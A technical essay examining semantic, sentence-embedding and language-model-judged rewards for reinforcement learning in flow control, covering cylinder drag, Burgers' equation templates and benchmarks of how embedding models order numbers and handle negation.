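Flow-control researchers still mostly write their rewards as short formulas. *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (2026) describes the usual reward as a low-dimensional stand-in for an engineering aim such as drag, lift or heat transfer. For a cylinder, Becktepe and colleagues use

r = C_D,ref − C_D − w·|C_L|

where C_D is the drag coefficient, C_D,ref its value without control, C_L the lift coefficient (the sideways force) and w a weight. Both coefficients are averages over the time between actions. Lagemann, Mokbel and colleagues (2025), in *The HydroGym Reinforcement Learning Platform for Fluid Dynamics*, use a similar formula, and for a group of three cylinders they explain that the weight keeps policies from exploiting lopsided lift.

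The lift term can greatly affect how quickly an agent learns to reduce drag. In the towing experiments of Fan and colleagues, an agent with a small penalty on squared lift came close to the lowest drag in about 10 runs. Without that penalty, the agent stayed at a higher drag until about run 155. *A review on deep reinforcement learning for fluid mechanics* (2021) reports lift weights from 0.2 to 1 in the cylinder studies it covered, few of which penalised control effort.

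The best reply to the objection is that words are easier to write and revise than weights. A designer could ask for "low drag with little sideways force" without choosing the weight w, and could try other wordings before training. Words are also easier for other people to check. An engineer who thinks a drag of 0.3 is too high to call "mild" can see the problem in the list of phrases, but few people could tell whether a weight of 0.1 on squared lift is right just by looking at it.

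The drag experiment does not test this reply, because its reward has only one quantity, so there is no weight to replace. If the sentence described both drag and lift, the encoder would implicitly set the trade-off between them, as it does between angle and speed for the pendulum. Engineers have other ways to avoid choosing weights. *Active Flow Control for Bluff Body Drag Reduction Using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) expresses every reward term in units of power, so the terms can be added without tuned weights, and achieves nearly the best possible drag reduction. In *Policy-DRIFT* (2026), Mahajan, Wang and colleagues reward the agent for matching a complete target flow produced by a generative model. In a simulated channel, this cut drag by 49 per cent and used about one thirty-seventh of the control energy of an agent with a drag-only reward. The designers still had to write a formula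 for drag and energy to select the target.

Changing the wording also has less predictable effects than changing a weight. Doubling w doubles the penalty on lift. Replacing "minimal" with "mild" should lower the reward, but in the drag task it made almost no difference.

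## Controlling Burgers' equation: a reward that does not rise steadily with progress

In Liang and colleagues' remaining task, the agent must bring a moving fluid to rest. The fluid obeys Burgers' equation, a simplified model of flow along a line. This is the only one of their three tasks in which the semantic agent did clearly worse than an agent with a numerical reward. They attribute much of the difference to the semantic reward, which does not always rise as the fluid slows down.

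### The equation, the actuators and the sensors

Burgers' equation describes the velocity u of the fluid at each position x on the line and each time t:

∂u/∂t + u·∂u/∂x − ν·∂²u/∂x² = a(x, t)

The first term, ∂u/∂t, is the rate at which the velocity changes at a fixed point. The second, u·∂u/∂x, appears because the fluid carries its own velocity along. Where fast fluid is behind slow fluid, it catches up, and the velocity changes more steeply between them. The third term represents viscosity, the internal friction that evens out differences in velocity, and ν sets its strength. On the right-hand side, a(x, t) is the force the controller applies.

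Without viscosity, the steepening ends in a shock, a sudden jump in velocity. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2023), whose *Controlgym* library of control tasks includes this equation, explain that a low ν gives shock-like fronts that stay smooth, while a high ν makes the velocity spread out like heat. Liang and colleagues use ν = 0.001. At that value, a front where the velocity drops by 1 takes up only about 2 per cent of a line of length 1.

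The agent controls the fluid through eight actuators:

a(x, t) = a₀(t)·φ₀(x) + a₁(t)·φ₁(x) + … + a₇(t)·φ₇(x)

Each φ is constant on one stretch of the line and zero elsewhere, so each actuator pushes evenly on its own stretch. At every step the agent chooses the eight strengths a₀ to a₇. Ten sensors measure the velocity. Liang and colleagues do not name their simulator, but its equation, viscosity and actuator shape match those of Controlgym, which spaces its sensors evenly. If their sensors are spaced the same way, neighbouring ones are a tenth of the line apart, and a steep front fits easily between two of them.

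The physical objective is the L2 norm of the ten readings, which the agent should bring to zero:

‖u‖₂ = √(u₁² + u₂² + … + u₁₀²)

A norm of 0.2 could mean a speed of 0.063 at all ten sensors, or 0.2 at one sensor and none at the other nine. The norm doesn't cover the fluid between the sensors. It also doesn't include the control forces, whereas Controlgym's own reward subtracts a penalty for large ones.

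### A third worse than the numerical reward

Liang and colleagues show one run of 100 time steps. The fluid starts with strong fluctuations, the agent brings the norm down to about 0.2, and the semantic reward trends upwards. So the agent learned a good part of the task from sentences alone.

As with the pendulum, they compared 100 runs of this agent with 100 runs of one trained on a numerical reward, here −‖u‖₂, and scored both by that reward. The semantic agent averaged −42 (standard deviation 3.4), about a third worse than the numerical agent's −31 (standard deviation 2.6). If these scores are totals over 100 steps, the norm averaged 0.42 under the semantic agent and 0.31 under the numerical agent.

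The 11-point gap is more than three times the larger standard deviation, so differences between starting states cannot explain it. Luck in training might explain part of it, as in the other two tasks. Liang and colleagues call the Burgers result "not particularly satisfactory" in their conclusion.

No one would have expected this from the rank correlations. The text gives τ = 0.7 and ρ = 0.9 for the run shown, while the summary table gives averages of −0.61 and −0.79. The change of sign presumably has the same cause as in the pendulum task. A τ of magnitude 0.7 means that the reward puts 85 per cent of pairs of states in the right order, and a magnitude of 0.61 means about 80 per cent.

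### Can high dimension explain the gap?

Liang and colleagues attribute the lower score to the "inherent sparsity of the semantic space", particularly in tasks with many state and action variables, where the reward does not always rise with progress. They warn that the agent may settle in a local optimum, a state that scores better than its neighbours but is not the best. They suspect that irregularities in the templates GPT-4o generated also contributed to the lower score.

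They do not define sparsity. It could mean that the describer has few sentences for a great many states, but that can't account for a gap of 11 points. The describer does have few sentences. It reduces the ten readings to their norm and writes a label followed by the norm to two decimal places, so up to a norm of 1.1 it can produce only about 120 sentences, compared with about a million for the pendulum. But the numerical reward depends on the same norm, and rounding changes the norm by at most 0.005. An agent rewarded with the negative of the rounded norm would train on almost the same numbers as the baseline agent.

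The number of variables is also a poor explanation, at least by itself, because both agents control the same fluid and must coordinate eight forces. They differ only in how the norm is turned into a reward. One agent's reward is the negative of the norm, while the other's is computed by an encoder from the norm, written to two decimals with a label. Having many variables may still make a misleading reward more harmful, since an agent with more forces to coordinate has more to learn by trial and error.

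*Interpretable and Efficient Data-driven Discovery and Control of Distributed Systems* (Wolf, Botteghi and colleagues, 2024) gives some evidence that extra variables need not hurt when the reward is numerical. Wolf and colleagues trained PPO on Controlgym's version of the task, also with eight actuators. From random starts, an agent with 256 sensors did better than one with 48, scoring −8.5 rather than −85 over the first second. The comparison is imperfect because their fluid was a thousand times more viscous in training, which makes it much easier to calm, and because the training reward for the 48-sensor agent covered only those 48 points. On a harder test, with a larger initial disturbance and lower viscosity, the two agents scored about the same.

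### Eleven labels on two scales

The template is a more likely culprit. These are its labels:

| L2 norm | Label |
|---|---|
| below 0.2 | Level A |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | Level B |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | Level C |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | Level D |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | Level E |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | excellent |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | better |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | good |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | normal |
| 1.0 to 1.1 | bad |
| 1.1 or more | collapse |

As the norm falls from above 1.1, the labels improve from "collapse" to "excellent". At 0.6 they switch to letters, starting with "Level E", which an ordinary reader would take as a step down from "excellent" although the fluid has become calmer. Someone may have written the six words as a complete scale and added the letters later, when the agent got below 0.6.

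Among the six words, "better" is an odd choice for the step between "good" and "excellent", because it is a comparative with nothing to compare to. The letters form a sensible order only when read as grades, and nothing else in the sentence would indicate to an encoder that they are grades.

The harm done by the switch depends on the goal sentence, which Liang and colleagues do not give for this task. If the goal were "Level A 0.00", the five lettered labels would share a word with it and would probably score above the other six. The switch at 0.6 would then do little harm, but the order of "good", "better" and "excellent" would depend on how close each word is to "Level A". If the goal sentence contained the word "excellent", a fluid with a norm between 0.6 and 0.7 would match its wording best. The successful run is evidence against this possibility, because the agent went well below 0.6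 and its reward kept trending upwards.

Scores can dip on the way to the goal even without a faulty template. Zhang and colleagues tested the scores behind Reward-Zero on six robot episodes, using images taken at 0, 33, 66 and 100 per cent completion. The image-based score was higher at the end than at the start in all six, but it rose on only 13 of the 18 steps between neighbouring images and rose throughout in only two episodes. With the best methods that first turned the image into a caption, the score rose on 12 of the 18 steps and throughout in at most two episodes. The test is tiny, but the pattern is what one would expect if each step independently had a 72 per cent chance of a rise. All three steps in an episode would then rise 37 per cent of the time, or in about two episodes out of six. The Burgers template has ten boundaries between labels, so at the same rate the reward would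 have about a 4 per cent chance of rising at all of them.

*SRPO* (2025) compares ways of estimating progress for robots that act on images and instructions. Two scores based on image similarity fluctuated as the task advanced, while a score based on embeddings of whole trajectories rose more steadily, and policies trained on it did better. This fits the view that monotonicity matters, but the scores also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

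### Separating bad wording from high dimension

The Burgers text depends on a single number, as the drag text did, so Liang and colleagues can't tell whether the semantic reward fell short because the task is high-dimensional or because the list of labels is muddled. To test the wording, an experiment could keep the norm as the only input and either replace the labels with an ordered set, such as Level A to Level K, or print only the number. If either change closed the gap, that would show the wording was at fault.

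A test of dimension would require the describer to report all ten sensor readings in one sentence. The fair comparison would be an agent whose numerical reward uses the same ten readings, with several training runs for each version.

A third experiment would isolate the effect of monotonicity without changing the wording. An engineer could compute the scores of all 120 or so sentences, sort them, and assign the highest score to the lowest norm, the next highest to the next lowest, and so on. The agent would train on the same set of scores, but the reward would never dip as the norm fell, so any improvement would come from the order. Before training, a plot of the unsorted scores against the norm would show whether the reward falls between "excellent" and "Level E".

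### What a dip does to an agent

A dip in similarity affects the best policy differently from the search for that policy. In an invented example, a state has a similarity of 0.93 to the goal, and the only path to the goal passes through states at 0.91 and 0.95 before reaching 1.00, where the agent can stay. The agent's reward is the similarity of each state it enters, and it can either stay in the first state for good or cross the dip.

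With the discount factor of 0.99 that Liang and colleagues used, the returns are:

staying: 0.93 / (1 − 0.99) = 93

crossing: 0.91 + 0.99·0.95 + 0.99²·1.00 / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 99.9

Crossing is better, because a small loss at the beginning buys a higher reward on every later step. With a discount factor of 0.3, later rewards count for so little that the order reverses:

staying: 0.93 / (1 − 0.3) ≈ 1.329

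crossing: 0.91 + 0.3·0.95 + 0.3²·1.00 / (1 − 0.3) ≈ 1.324

The two choices have equal value at a discount factor of about 0.35. At 0.99, a dip of this size does not change the best policy, so a non-monotonic reward can still favor what the agent should eventually do.

The agent still has to find that policy, and PPO changes the current one only in small steps. Suppose that in each state the agent moves forward, towards the goal, 10 per cent of the time and otherwise slips back one state (or stays, if it is in the first). Moving forward from the first state immediately lowers the reward by 0.02, and the agent will most likely slip back before it reaches 1.00. With all later rewards included at a discount factor of 0.99, moving forward is worth 0.017 less than staying, so PPO makes it rarer. If the agent instead moved forward half the time, doing so would be worth 0.033 more than staying, and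 PPO would make it more common. The two choices are worth the same when the agent moves forward about 30 per cent of the time. Even below that, the agent may learn to keep going if it often visits the state at 0.91, where moving forward is already worth more than slipping back, but it visits that state less often as it learns to stay in the first.

*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (2025) describes an agent that gets stuck in this way. The agent receives a reward for approaching a goal behind a wall and a large penalty for hitting the wall. The area in front of the wall scores well because it is near the goal. PPO moved there, its actions became less varied, and it never found the way around either end of the wall. The paper also describes this caution as a strength in other settings, because PPO builds on what already works.

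The usual remedy is an entropy bonus, an extra term in training that favours varied actions. Liang and colleagues gave it a weight of 0.01. According to *Evolutionary Policy Optimization* (2025), such bonuses often fail to produce the large changes in policy that an agent needs to leave a deceptive local optimum.

A dip in the Burgers reward would be particularly hard to avoid, because the reward depends only on the norm. Whatever combination of forces the agent uses, the norm must pass through the "Level E" range to get from 0.65 to a still fluid, unless a single action moves it across the range's full width of 0.1.

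Judging by the reported scores, the agent probably got stuck at 0.65 in at most a few runs. If the scores are totals, a run stuck there would score about −65. If one run in ten got stuck, the standard deviation would be at least 7, twice the reported 3.4. Instead, nearly all the runs must have scored moderately worse than the numerical agent's. An agent that always came to rest one label short of the numerical agent would score about 0.1 lower per step, or 10 points lower over 100 steps, which is close to the measured gap. A slower fall in the norm could also explain the gap. Plotting the average norm at each time step for both agents would distinguish these two explanations.

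### When the highest score is in the wrong place

A misplaced maximum in the reward is worse than a dip because it makes the wrong policy optimal. Suppose the sentence "excellent 0.65" scored 0.97 and the sentence for a still fluid scored 0.95. The best policy under that reward would keep the fluid moving with a norm of 0.65. More exploration would not help, and a better training algorithm would only reach that policy sooner.

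*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that a small amount of misplaced reward can cause this. In its three-state example, the agent waits in a common state with reward 0, passes through an intermediate state with reward −1, and reaches a goal with a large reward M before returning to the common state. If M is 100 and leaving the common state takes 100 steps on average, a full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 1 per step. If the reward function wrongly gives the intermediate state a reward of 5, staying there earns 5 per step by the faulty reward, while completing the cycle earns about 1. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible.

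This extreme sensitivity depends on the agent being unable to remain at the goal. A controller can hold a fluid still, so in the Burgers task, stopping at an intermediate state would be the best policy only if that state scored about as high as the goal. This makes a misplaced maximum less likely than a dip, though a template that uses "excellent" for a norm of 0.65 increases the risk of a misplaced maximum.

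Rank correlation is a weak safeguard against this error. If a reward ordered one state from each of the template's eleven ranges perfectly, except that it scored "excellent" highest, only five of the 55 pairs would be in the wrong order, giving τ = 0.82 and ρ = 0.86. Both values are better than the averages Liang and colleagues report for this task, but an agent that maximised such a reward would never calm the fluid.

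### Many variables in one sentence

Liang and colleagues expect semantic rewards to work less well as the number of variables grows. This is plausible but still an inference, because none of their three describers outputs more than two variables.

If each of the ten sensor readings could take any value from −1.00 to 1.00 in steps of 0.01, the describer could write about 10²³ different sentences. An engineer can check 120 scores in advance, or even the million for the pendulum, but not this many. A training run of a million steps would also produce almost none of these sentences, so the agent would depend on the encoder to give similar states similar scores.

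The encoder would also have to combine ten sensor readings, implicitly weighting each one, whereas for the pendulum it weighted only two quantities. The norm treats all ten sensors alike and ignores minus signs, but the encoder may not, as with the pendulum's angle. If the fluid slowed down at nine sensors and sped up slightly at the tenth, the norm would usually fall, but the similarity might rise or fall depending on which digits and minus signs had changed. Zhang and colleagues noticed a related problem in their caption-based scores, where the sentence encoder gave similar vectors to captions with different meanings. Changing one number in a long list of readings alters only a small part of the text, so it may affect the embedding even less.

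When the reward depends only on the norm, however, a dip blocks every route to the goal. If the reward depended on all ten readings, a dip might affect only some combinations of them, and the agent could avoid it by calming the fluid in a different order. The experiment with all ten readings in the sentence would show whether the extra routes make up for the extra errors.

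## Testing whether sentence embeddings order physical quantities

Liang and colleagues assume that a sentence about a state near the goal has an embedding near that of the goal sentence. Their control experiments test this only indirectly, because the results also depend on the template, the agent and the simulator. The assumption can be tested directly, without an agent, by embedding sentences about quantities whose true distances are known. Physical measurements are ideal for this, since 2 metres is clearly closer to 3 metres than to 7.

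### Lengths, masses, volumes and times

Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, tested whether 24 embedding models order physical quantities. Some of the models were small and several years old, while others were built on recent large language models. The test used phrases such as "5 meters" for lengths, masses, volumes and times. Each set of phrases covered one range in about 20 steps: 0 to 10, 0 to 1,000, 1 to 100,000, −100 to 100, or numbers in scientific notation.

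To score a model, they took one phrase as an anchor, ranked the others by cosine similarity to it, and used Kendall's τ to compare that ranking with the ranking by true distance. They repeated this with each phrase as the anchor and averaged the τ values over anchors, units and ranges. The test closely resembles a semantic reward, with the anchor serving as the goal sentence.

| Model | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the right order |
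|---|---|---|
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct (highest) | 0.50 | 75% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.43 | 72% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 0.40 | 70% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 0.38 | 69% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.37 | 69% |
| embeddinggemma-300m (lowest) | 0.25 | 63% |
| Average of all 24 | 0.36 | 68% |

Every model did better than chance (τ = 0), but none did well. The encoder from the pendulum and fluid experiments, all-mpnet-base-v2, came third, so Liang and colleagues could have gained little by picking another model from this list. Size made no clear difference. Of the three Qwen3 models, which have 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, the largest scored lowest. Newer models were not consistently better than older ones either.

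The range from 0 to 10 was among the hardest, with an average τ between 0.28 and 0.33 depending on the unit. On the range up to 100,000, the average was between 0.36 and 0.45. The models are somewhat better at ordering numbers in the tens and thousands than numbers such as 2, 2.5 and 3. This is a drawback for control, because the final corrections depend on small differences.

### Shared characters

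Part of the trouble in the small range comes from number notation. In the two models examined most closely, all-mpnet-base-v2 and the smallest Qwen3 model, "2.5 meters" is more similar to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters". The embeddings group whole numbers with whole numbers and decimals with decimals, so a plot of all pairs shows alternating light and dark squares, which Opitz and Michail call the checker pattern.

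This suggests that the models respond more to the characters in a number than to its value. To check, Opitz and Michail drew 50 whole numbers and 50 numbers with five decimals, all between −1,000 and 1,000. For every pair, they compared the cosine similarity with the numerical distance and with the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. They counted edits both in characters and in tokens, the chunks of text a model takes as input. In 19 of the 24 models, at least one of the two edit distances tracked similarity more closely than numerical distance did.

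For all-mpnet-base-v2, the links to characters and to value were almost equally strong, with a τ of 0.28 for characters and 0.26 for value. When both numbers were decimals, the link to value was stronger, at 0.41 against 0.32. The pendulum template writes every number to two decimal places, so it produces only pairs of this kind and avoids the checker pattern among its state descriptions. The goal sentence "The state is at θ=0" does not follow this format, so "θ=0.00" would be safer.

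Spelling can even help when the target is zero. The number of characters in which a two-decimal number differs from 0.00 is its number of non-zero digits. This is one for 0.05, two for 0.57 and three for 1.57. A reward that depended only on this count, and fell as the count rose, would still have a τ of 0.37 with closeness to zero over the 315 values from 0.00 to 3.14. But it would score 1.00, 2.00 and 3.00 as highly as 0.01, so an agent could lose reward by moving closer to zero, from 1.00 to 0.57.

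Generative models show a similar mixture. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) collected models' ratings of how similar two integers between 0 and 999 are. The ratings looked like a blend of edit distance and distance on a logarithmic scale, on which 1 and 2 are as far apart as 100 and 200.

### Answers that differ only in a number

A goal can set a limit instead of naming an exact value. For "Keep the drag below 0.1", an encoder would have to place a description of 0.05 closer to the goal than a description of 0.3. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of comparison with EmbedNum-1K, a set of 1,000 finance questions. Each question comes with two answers that differ only in one number. For the question of who owns over 15 per cent of a company, one answer gives an investor a 20 per cent stake and the other a 5 per cent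 stake. A model is right if the question's embedding is closer to the correct answer's than to the other's. Half the questions require a value above a threshold, and half require one below it.

Across 13 models and 18 ways of writing the numbers, average accuracy was 54 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Models built on large language models averaged 56 per cent, and older models similar to Google's BERT (2018) averaged 51 per cent. NV-Embed-v2 had the highest single score. The table shows some of the number formats. MPNet is the architecture underlying all-mpnet-base-v2.

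| Number format | Average of 13 models | MPNet | NV-Embed-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 62% | 53% | 74% |
| 8% | 60% | 54% | 67% |
| 8 | 56% | 53% | 62% |
| 8.67 | 51% | 52% | 52% |
| 3035 | 50% | 50% | 49% |

With 1,000 questions, chance alone moves a score by about 1.6 points, so the scores in the last two rows are indistinguishable from guessing. Accuracy fell as the number of significant digits rose. Deng and colleagues suspect this happens because models split long numbers into several tokens, which can obscure their size. Writing the numbers out in words helped most models slightly, so splitting cannot be the whole explanation.

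The models also did markedly better on "above" questions than on "below" questions. A model that always placed the larger number closer to the question, regardless of wording, would get every "above" question right and every "below" question wrong. Some of the accuracy on "above" questions may therefore come from this bias rather than from comparing numbers with the threshold. The weaker results on "below" questions matter for control because most control objectives involve reducing a quantity, such as drag, error or energy.

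Models built on language models have the advantage on EmbedNum-1K, but Opitz and Michail's table has all-mpnet-base-v2 ahead of all three Qwen3 models. The results may differ because the two tests measure different abilities. EmbedNum-1K requires a model to connect the word "over" with a number, and a larger model's command of language could help with that. Opitz and Michail's test requires ranking measurements such as "5 meters" and "8 meters", which involves no such word. Their test is the better guide when the goal sentence is a filled-in copy of the state template. EmbedNum-1K is the better guide when the goal states a limit, and its results give little reason to trust a small encoder with such a goal.

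### Negation

Goals often include a negation, such as "the arm should not touch the wall" or "the flow should not separate." Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, gave ten embedding models a sentence, a paraphrase of it and its negation, and counted how often the paraphrase was more similar to the original than the negation was. For a sentence reporting that polar bear DNA may help fight obesity, most of the models placed the negation closer to the original than the paraphrase, even though human raters had judged the paraphrase almost identical in meaning.

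Over the whole test, all-mpnet-base-v2 favoured the paraphrase 71 per cent of the time (chance is 50). On a harder test with three candidates, which combined negation with opposites (as in "not bad" for "good"), it scored 31 per cent, slightly below chance (33 per cent). Other models of similar size scored up to 55 per cent, one about five times as large scored 69, and one with seven billion parameters scored 82. The choice of encoder matters a great deal here, unlike in the measurement test.

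Such tests can exaggerate the problem. A negation usually keeps all the words of the original and adds one, while a paraphrase replaces most of them, so a model that responds partly to wording will seem insensitive to meaning. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) compared reversals with paraphrases that shared just as many words with the original. The two strongest encoders then gave the paraphrase the higher similarity in 79 to 90 per cent of comparisons. The study used only ten pairs per condition, but differences in word overlap can distort any test of this kind.

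A describer, however, fills the same template at every step, so it produces the pairs that cause trouble, such as "the arm is touching the wall" and "the arm is not touching the wall", which differ only by the word "not". If the second is the goal, the first would still get a high score, and the reward for moving off the wall could be very small. It is safer to state the goal positively ("the arm is in free space") and to describe contact in very different words.

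### Is the number missing, or does cosine similarity miss it?

A low τ could mean that an embedding does not encode the size of the number, or that it does but cosine similarity reflects it poorly. Cosine similarity weights all 768 entries of the vector equally, so if only a few entries encode the size, they would hardly affect the result.

Opitz and Michail tried to separate these possibilities with a linear probe, a simple model that learns one weight for each embedding entry. They trained it to predict the physical distance from the absolute differences between the entries of two embeddings. On held-out measurements, the average τ rose only from 0.33 to 0.36, and for all-mpnet-base-v2 from 0.40 to 0.43. One model gained 12 points and a few got worse, but none exceeded 0.52. Opitz and Michail conclude that poor calibration of the similarity function does not explain the weak ordering.

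Their probe could, however, miss a number that the embedding encodes. Suppose a two-entry embedding stored each number as the sum of its entries, with 5 as (5, 0) and 6 as (1, 5). The differences between the entries are −4 and +5, which sum to the correct distance of 1. The probe discards the signs, leaving 4 and 5, which sum to 9. A better check is to predict each number from its own embedding and then subtract the predictions.

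Deng and colleagues did the first half of this. They fitted a linear regression that predicted the number in an answer from the answer's embedding. They report that the BERT-like models gave the better fit, although those models had done worse at choosing answers, and conclude that readable numbers do not guarantee useful ones. But the statistic behind this conclusion had broken down. They used the adjusted R²:

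adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²)·(n − 1) / (n − p − 1)

Here R² is the share of the variation that the regression explains, n is the number of test sentences, and p is the number of entries in the embedding. Adjusted R² should never exceed 1, but all of their values do, ranging from 1.01 to 4.98, because p was larger than n. This makes the denominator negative, so a higher value indicates a worse fit. If they tested on 300 answers, as their 70/30 split implies, the ordinary R² was about 0.76 for MPNet and between about 0.7 and 0.9 for the models built on language models. This mostly reverses their comparison. It also means that a linear formula can recover much of a number's size from the embedding of a whole sentence, even for a model whose cosine similarities choose between answers hardly better than chance.

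Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019) showed in *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?* that small networks trained on labelled examples could read the size of numbers up to 1,000 quite accurately from the word vectors of the 2010s. The results were less exact for BERT, which splits longer numbers into pieces, and the networks failed on numbers outside the range of their training examples. These findings are now mainly of historical interest, but they show that whether an embedding contains a number is a separate question from whether similar numbers have similar embeddings.

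Evidence on negation agrees with this. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) studied models that embed images and text in a common space. Adding "not" moved the text embedding in a fairly consistent direction, but the similarity score did not use that shift.

Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, question cosine similarity more generally. With each of four models, they represented sentences in several ways, such as the average of the token vectors and the vector of a special token that stands for the whole sentence. In two of the models, these two vectors were almost at right angles but did about equally well on a large set of language tasks. In a third, they were close together but performed very differently. Nastase and Merlo conclude that linguistic information lies in weighted combinations of vector entries, which cosine similarity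 does not reflect. Their models were general-purpose ones from the BERT family, whereas all-mpnet-base-v2 was trained directly on cosine similarity. The measure therefore suits it better, at least for text like its training data.

### How a weak ordering can give a strong correlation

The pendulum run had a ρ of 0.90 and the drag task a ρ of −0.95, while the benchmark score was 0.43. Some of the gap arises because the benchmark reports τ, which is usually smaller than ρ for the same data. A τ of 0.43 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.6 if both quantities are normally distributed. In τ, the pendulum run scored 0.74 and the drag task 0.81 (ignoring the sign), compared with 0.43 on the benchmark.

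In the drag task, the verbal labels can account for the rest, because ordering the six phrases correctly is enough to give a τ of about 0.82. If the encoder also ordered the values within each phrase as well as the benchmark suggests, τ would rise to about 0.90. The measured τ was 0.81, so there is no sign that the digits helped. Sentence encoders learn to compare word meanings from their training pairs, and placing "negligible" nearer to "minimal" than to "severe" is a comparison of this kind.

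The pendulum template has no such labels, so the explanation must be different. One factor is that a reward uses a single fixed goal, while the benchmark averages over every anchor. An encoder may misjudge the distance between 3 and 7 and still place both correctly relative to 0. Its ordering around zero could be better or worse than its average, but shared digits help somewhat there, as the digit-counting example shows.

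The states that the agent visits probably matter more. Over a run split evenly between swinging and balancing, a reward that only told the two apart would already have a τ of about 0.50 and a ρ of 0.75. Telling them apart should be easy, since "θ=2.50, θ̇=−5.00" has little in common with "θ=0.01, θ̇=0.00". If the encoder also orders the other half of the pairs, those within each group, as well as it orders measurements, the expected correlations are

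τ ≈ 0.50·1 + 0.50·0.43 ≈ 0.72

ρ ≈ 0.75 + 0.25·0.6 = 0.90

The measured values were 0.74 and 0.90. The agreement is partly luck, because a pendulum sentence contains two numbers and a benchmark phrase only one. But by this calculation the results don't conflict, because an encoder that orders quantities poorly can still produce the published correlations. The average τ over all runs had a magnitude of 0.60. To reach that, the encoder would need a τ of only 0.20 within each group, which means putting 60 per cent of the group's pairs in the right order.

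An agent can still learn from such a reward because the pendulum passes through dozens of different sentences during a swing. The return adds up their scores, so the errors from a few misplaced sentences partly cancel out, while the broad difference between hanging and upright remains. Adding up scores helps less near the goal, where the agent may stay among a handful of sentences for many steps. Liang and colleagues could use their existing runs to compute τ over only the near-upright states, which would show how much guidance the reward gives there.

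### Remedies

Ordered labels are the remedy with the best evidence from control, since the drag template relied on them, but they limit how high τ can be expected to go. If k labels divide the states evenly and the encoder orders the labels perfectly, but not the states within each label, the expected τ is 1 − 1/k. Going from six labels to eleven raises it from 0.83 to 0.91. But neighbouring labels then differ less in meaning, and swapping two neighbouring pairs out of the eleven would lower τ by 0.07, nearly all of the gain. A handful of clearly different phrases is therefore better than a long scale, and the engineer still has to check their scores in advance, as the Burgers labels showed.

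Using a consistent number format takes no extra effort and removes the checker pattern. Shortening the template may also help. Deng and colleagues embedded 1,000 versions of a long sentence about a shareholder that differed only in an integer from 1 to 1,000. The similarities between neighbouring integers were all close to 1, while those between the bare numbers varied more. Most models also chose the right answer more often when a question had little text besides the number. Replacing "The state is at θ=1.20, θ̇=4.00" with just the two values might make the reward more sensitive to differences between states, although the language model would then contribute even less.

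Other researchers change how the encoder is trained. *NumColBERT* (Fujimaki and Kato, 2026) addresses search queries such as "companies with more than one billion dollars in R&D expenditure". Its model keeps a separate vector for each token and adds up the best matches between query and document, so one or two number tokens can easily have little effect on the total. Fujimaki and Kato add a gate that multiplies the vectors of important numbers by a learned factor. They also train the model to pull documents that meet a numerical condition closer to the query and push away documents that violate it. In tests on financial and medical text, this clearly beat ordinary fine-tuning and matched or beat systems that score numbers separately. However, because a search condition is either met or not, such training could teach an encoder that a drag of 0.05 satisfies "below 0.1" without teaching it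 that 0.3 is better than 0.5. To reach 0.1, the agent needs a reward that rises as drag falls.

An option that takes less computation is to leave the encoder unchanged and learn new weights for the entries of its embeddings. Cao gave more weight to entries in which a sentence matched its paraphrases better than its negations. With 1,000 training examples, this raised all-mpnet-base-v2's score on the harder negation test from 32 to 46 per cent, still far below what better encoders score without adjustment. For numbers, Deng and colleagues' regressions suggest that a probe that predicts the value directly from the embedding would do better than reweighted similarity. The probe would need training examples from the whole range that an agent might visit, including the bad states that only an untrained agent reaches, because Wallace and colleagues' probes failed outside their training range.

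Training either the encoder or the probe requires sentences paired with correct distances. Anyone who can supply those for every state already has a numerical reward. In the three control tasks, a probe would only recover the numbers that went into the describer. A probe would be more useful where people write the state descriptions, such as an operator's notes on how a machine is running, and someone has measured the physical objective for only some of them.

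## Asking a language model to judge the agent's behaviour

An engineer can give a generative language model the goal, a description of what the agent did and instructions for judging the behaviour against the goal. The model outputs yes or no, a mark out of ten, or a choice between two behaviours, and the engineer converts that answer into the reward. This is the most literal way to replace a formula with an objective in words. It takes far more computation per score than a sentence encoder, which can only measure how similar two texts are.

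### A yes or no after each game

In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues used GPT-3, an OpenAI model now several generations old, to judge an agent's behaviour. Their prompt had four parts: the task, the user's objective, a text version of the episode, and a question about whether the behaviour met the objective. A small program searched the reply for "Yes" or "No" and gave the agent a reward of 1 or 0. If it found neither, training skipped the episode.

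Kwon and colleagues used three kinds of game. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the agent accepts or rejects; a user might want it to reject any share below 30 per cent. The matrix games, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, have two players and four possible outcomes, with objectives like equal rewards. In Deal or No Deal, the agent negotiates over books, hats and balls in a given style, such as a stubborn one. They wrote each true objective as an exact rule and used it only to check the results.

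| Game | Judge's labels correct | Agent trained on the judge | Agent trained on the true objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game | 91% | 90% | 100% |
| Matrix games | 61% | 88% | 100% |
| Deal or No Deal | 90% | 80% | 84% |

In the matrix games, the agents did better than the labels because an agent needs to learn only one correct outcome, while GPT-3's reply counted as wrong if it named any wrong outcome. A small network trained on the same few examples labelled 67 per cent of cases correctly in the Ultimatum Game and 50 per cent in the negotiation. It needed hundreds more examples to match GPT-3 there.

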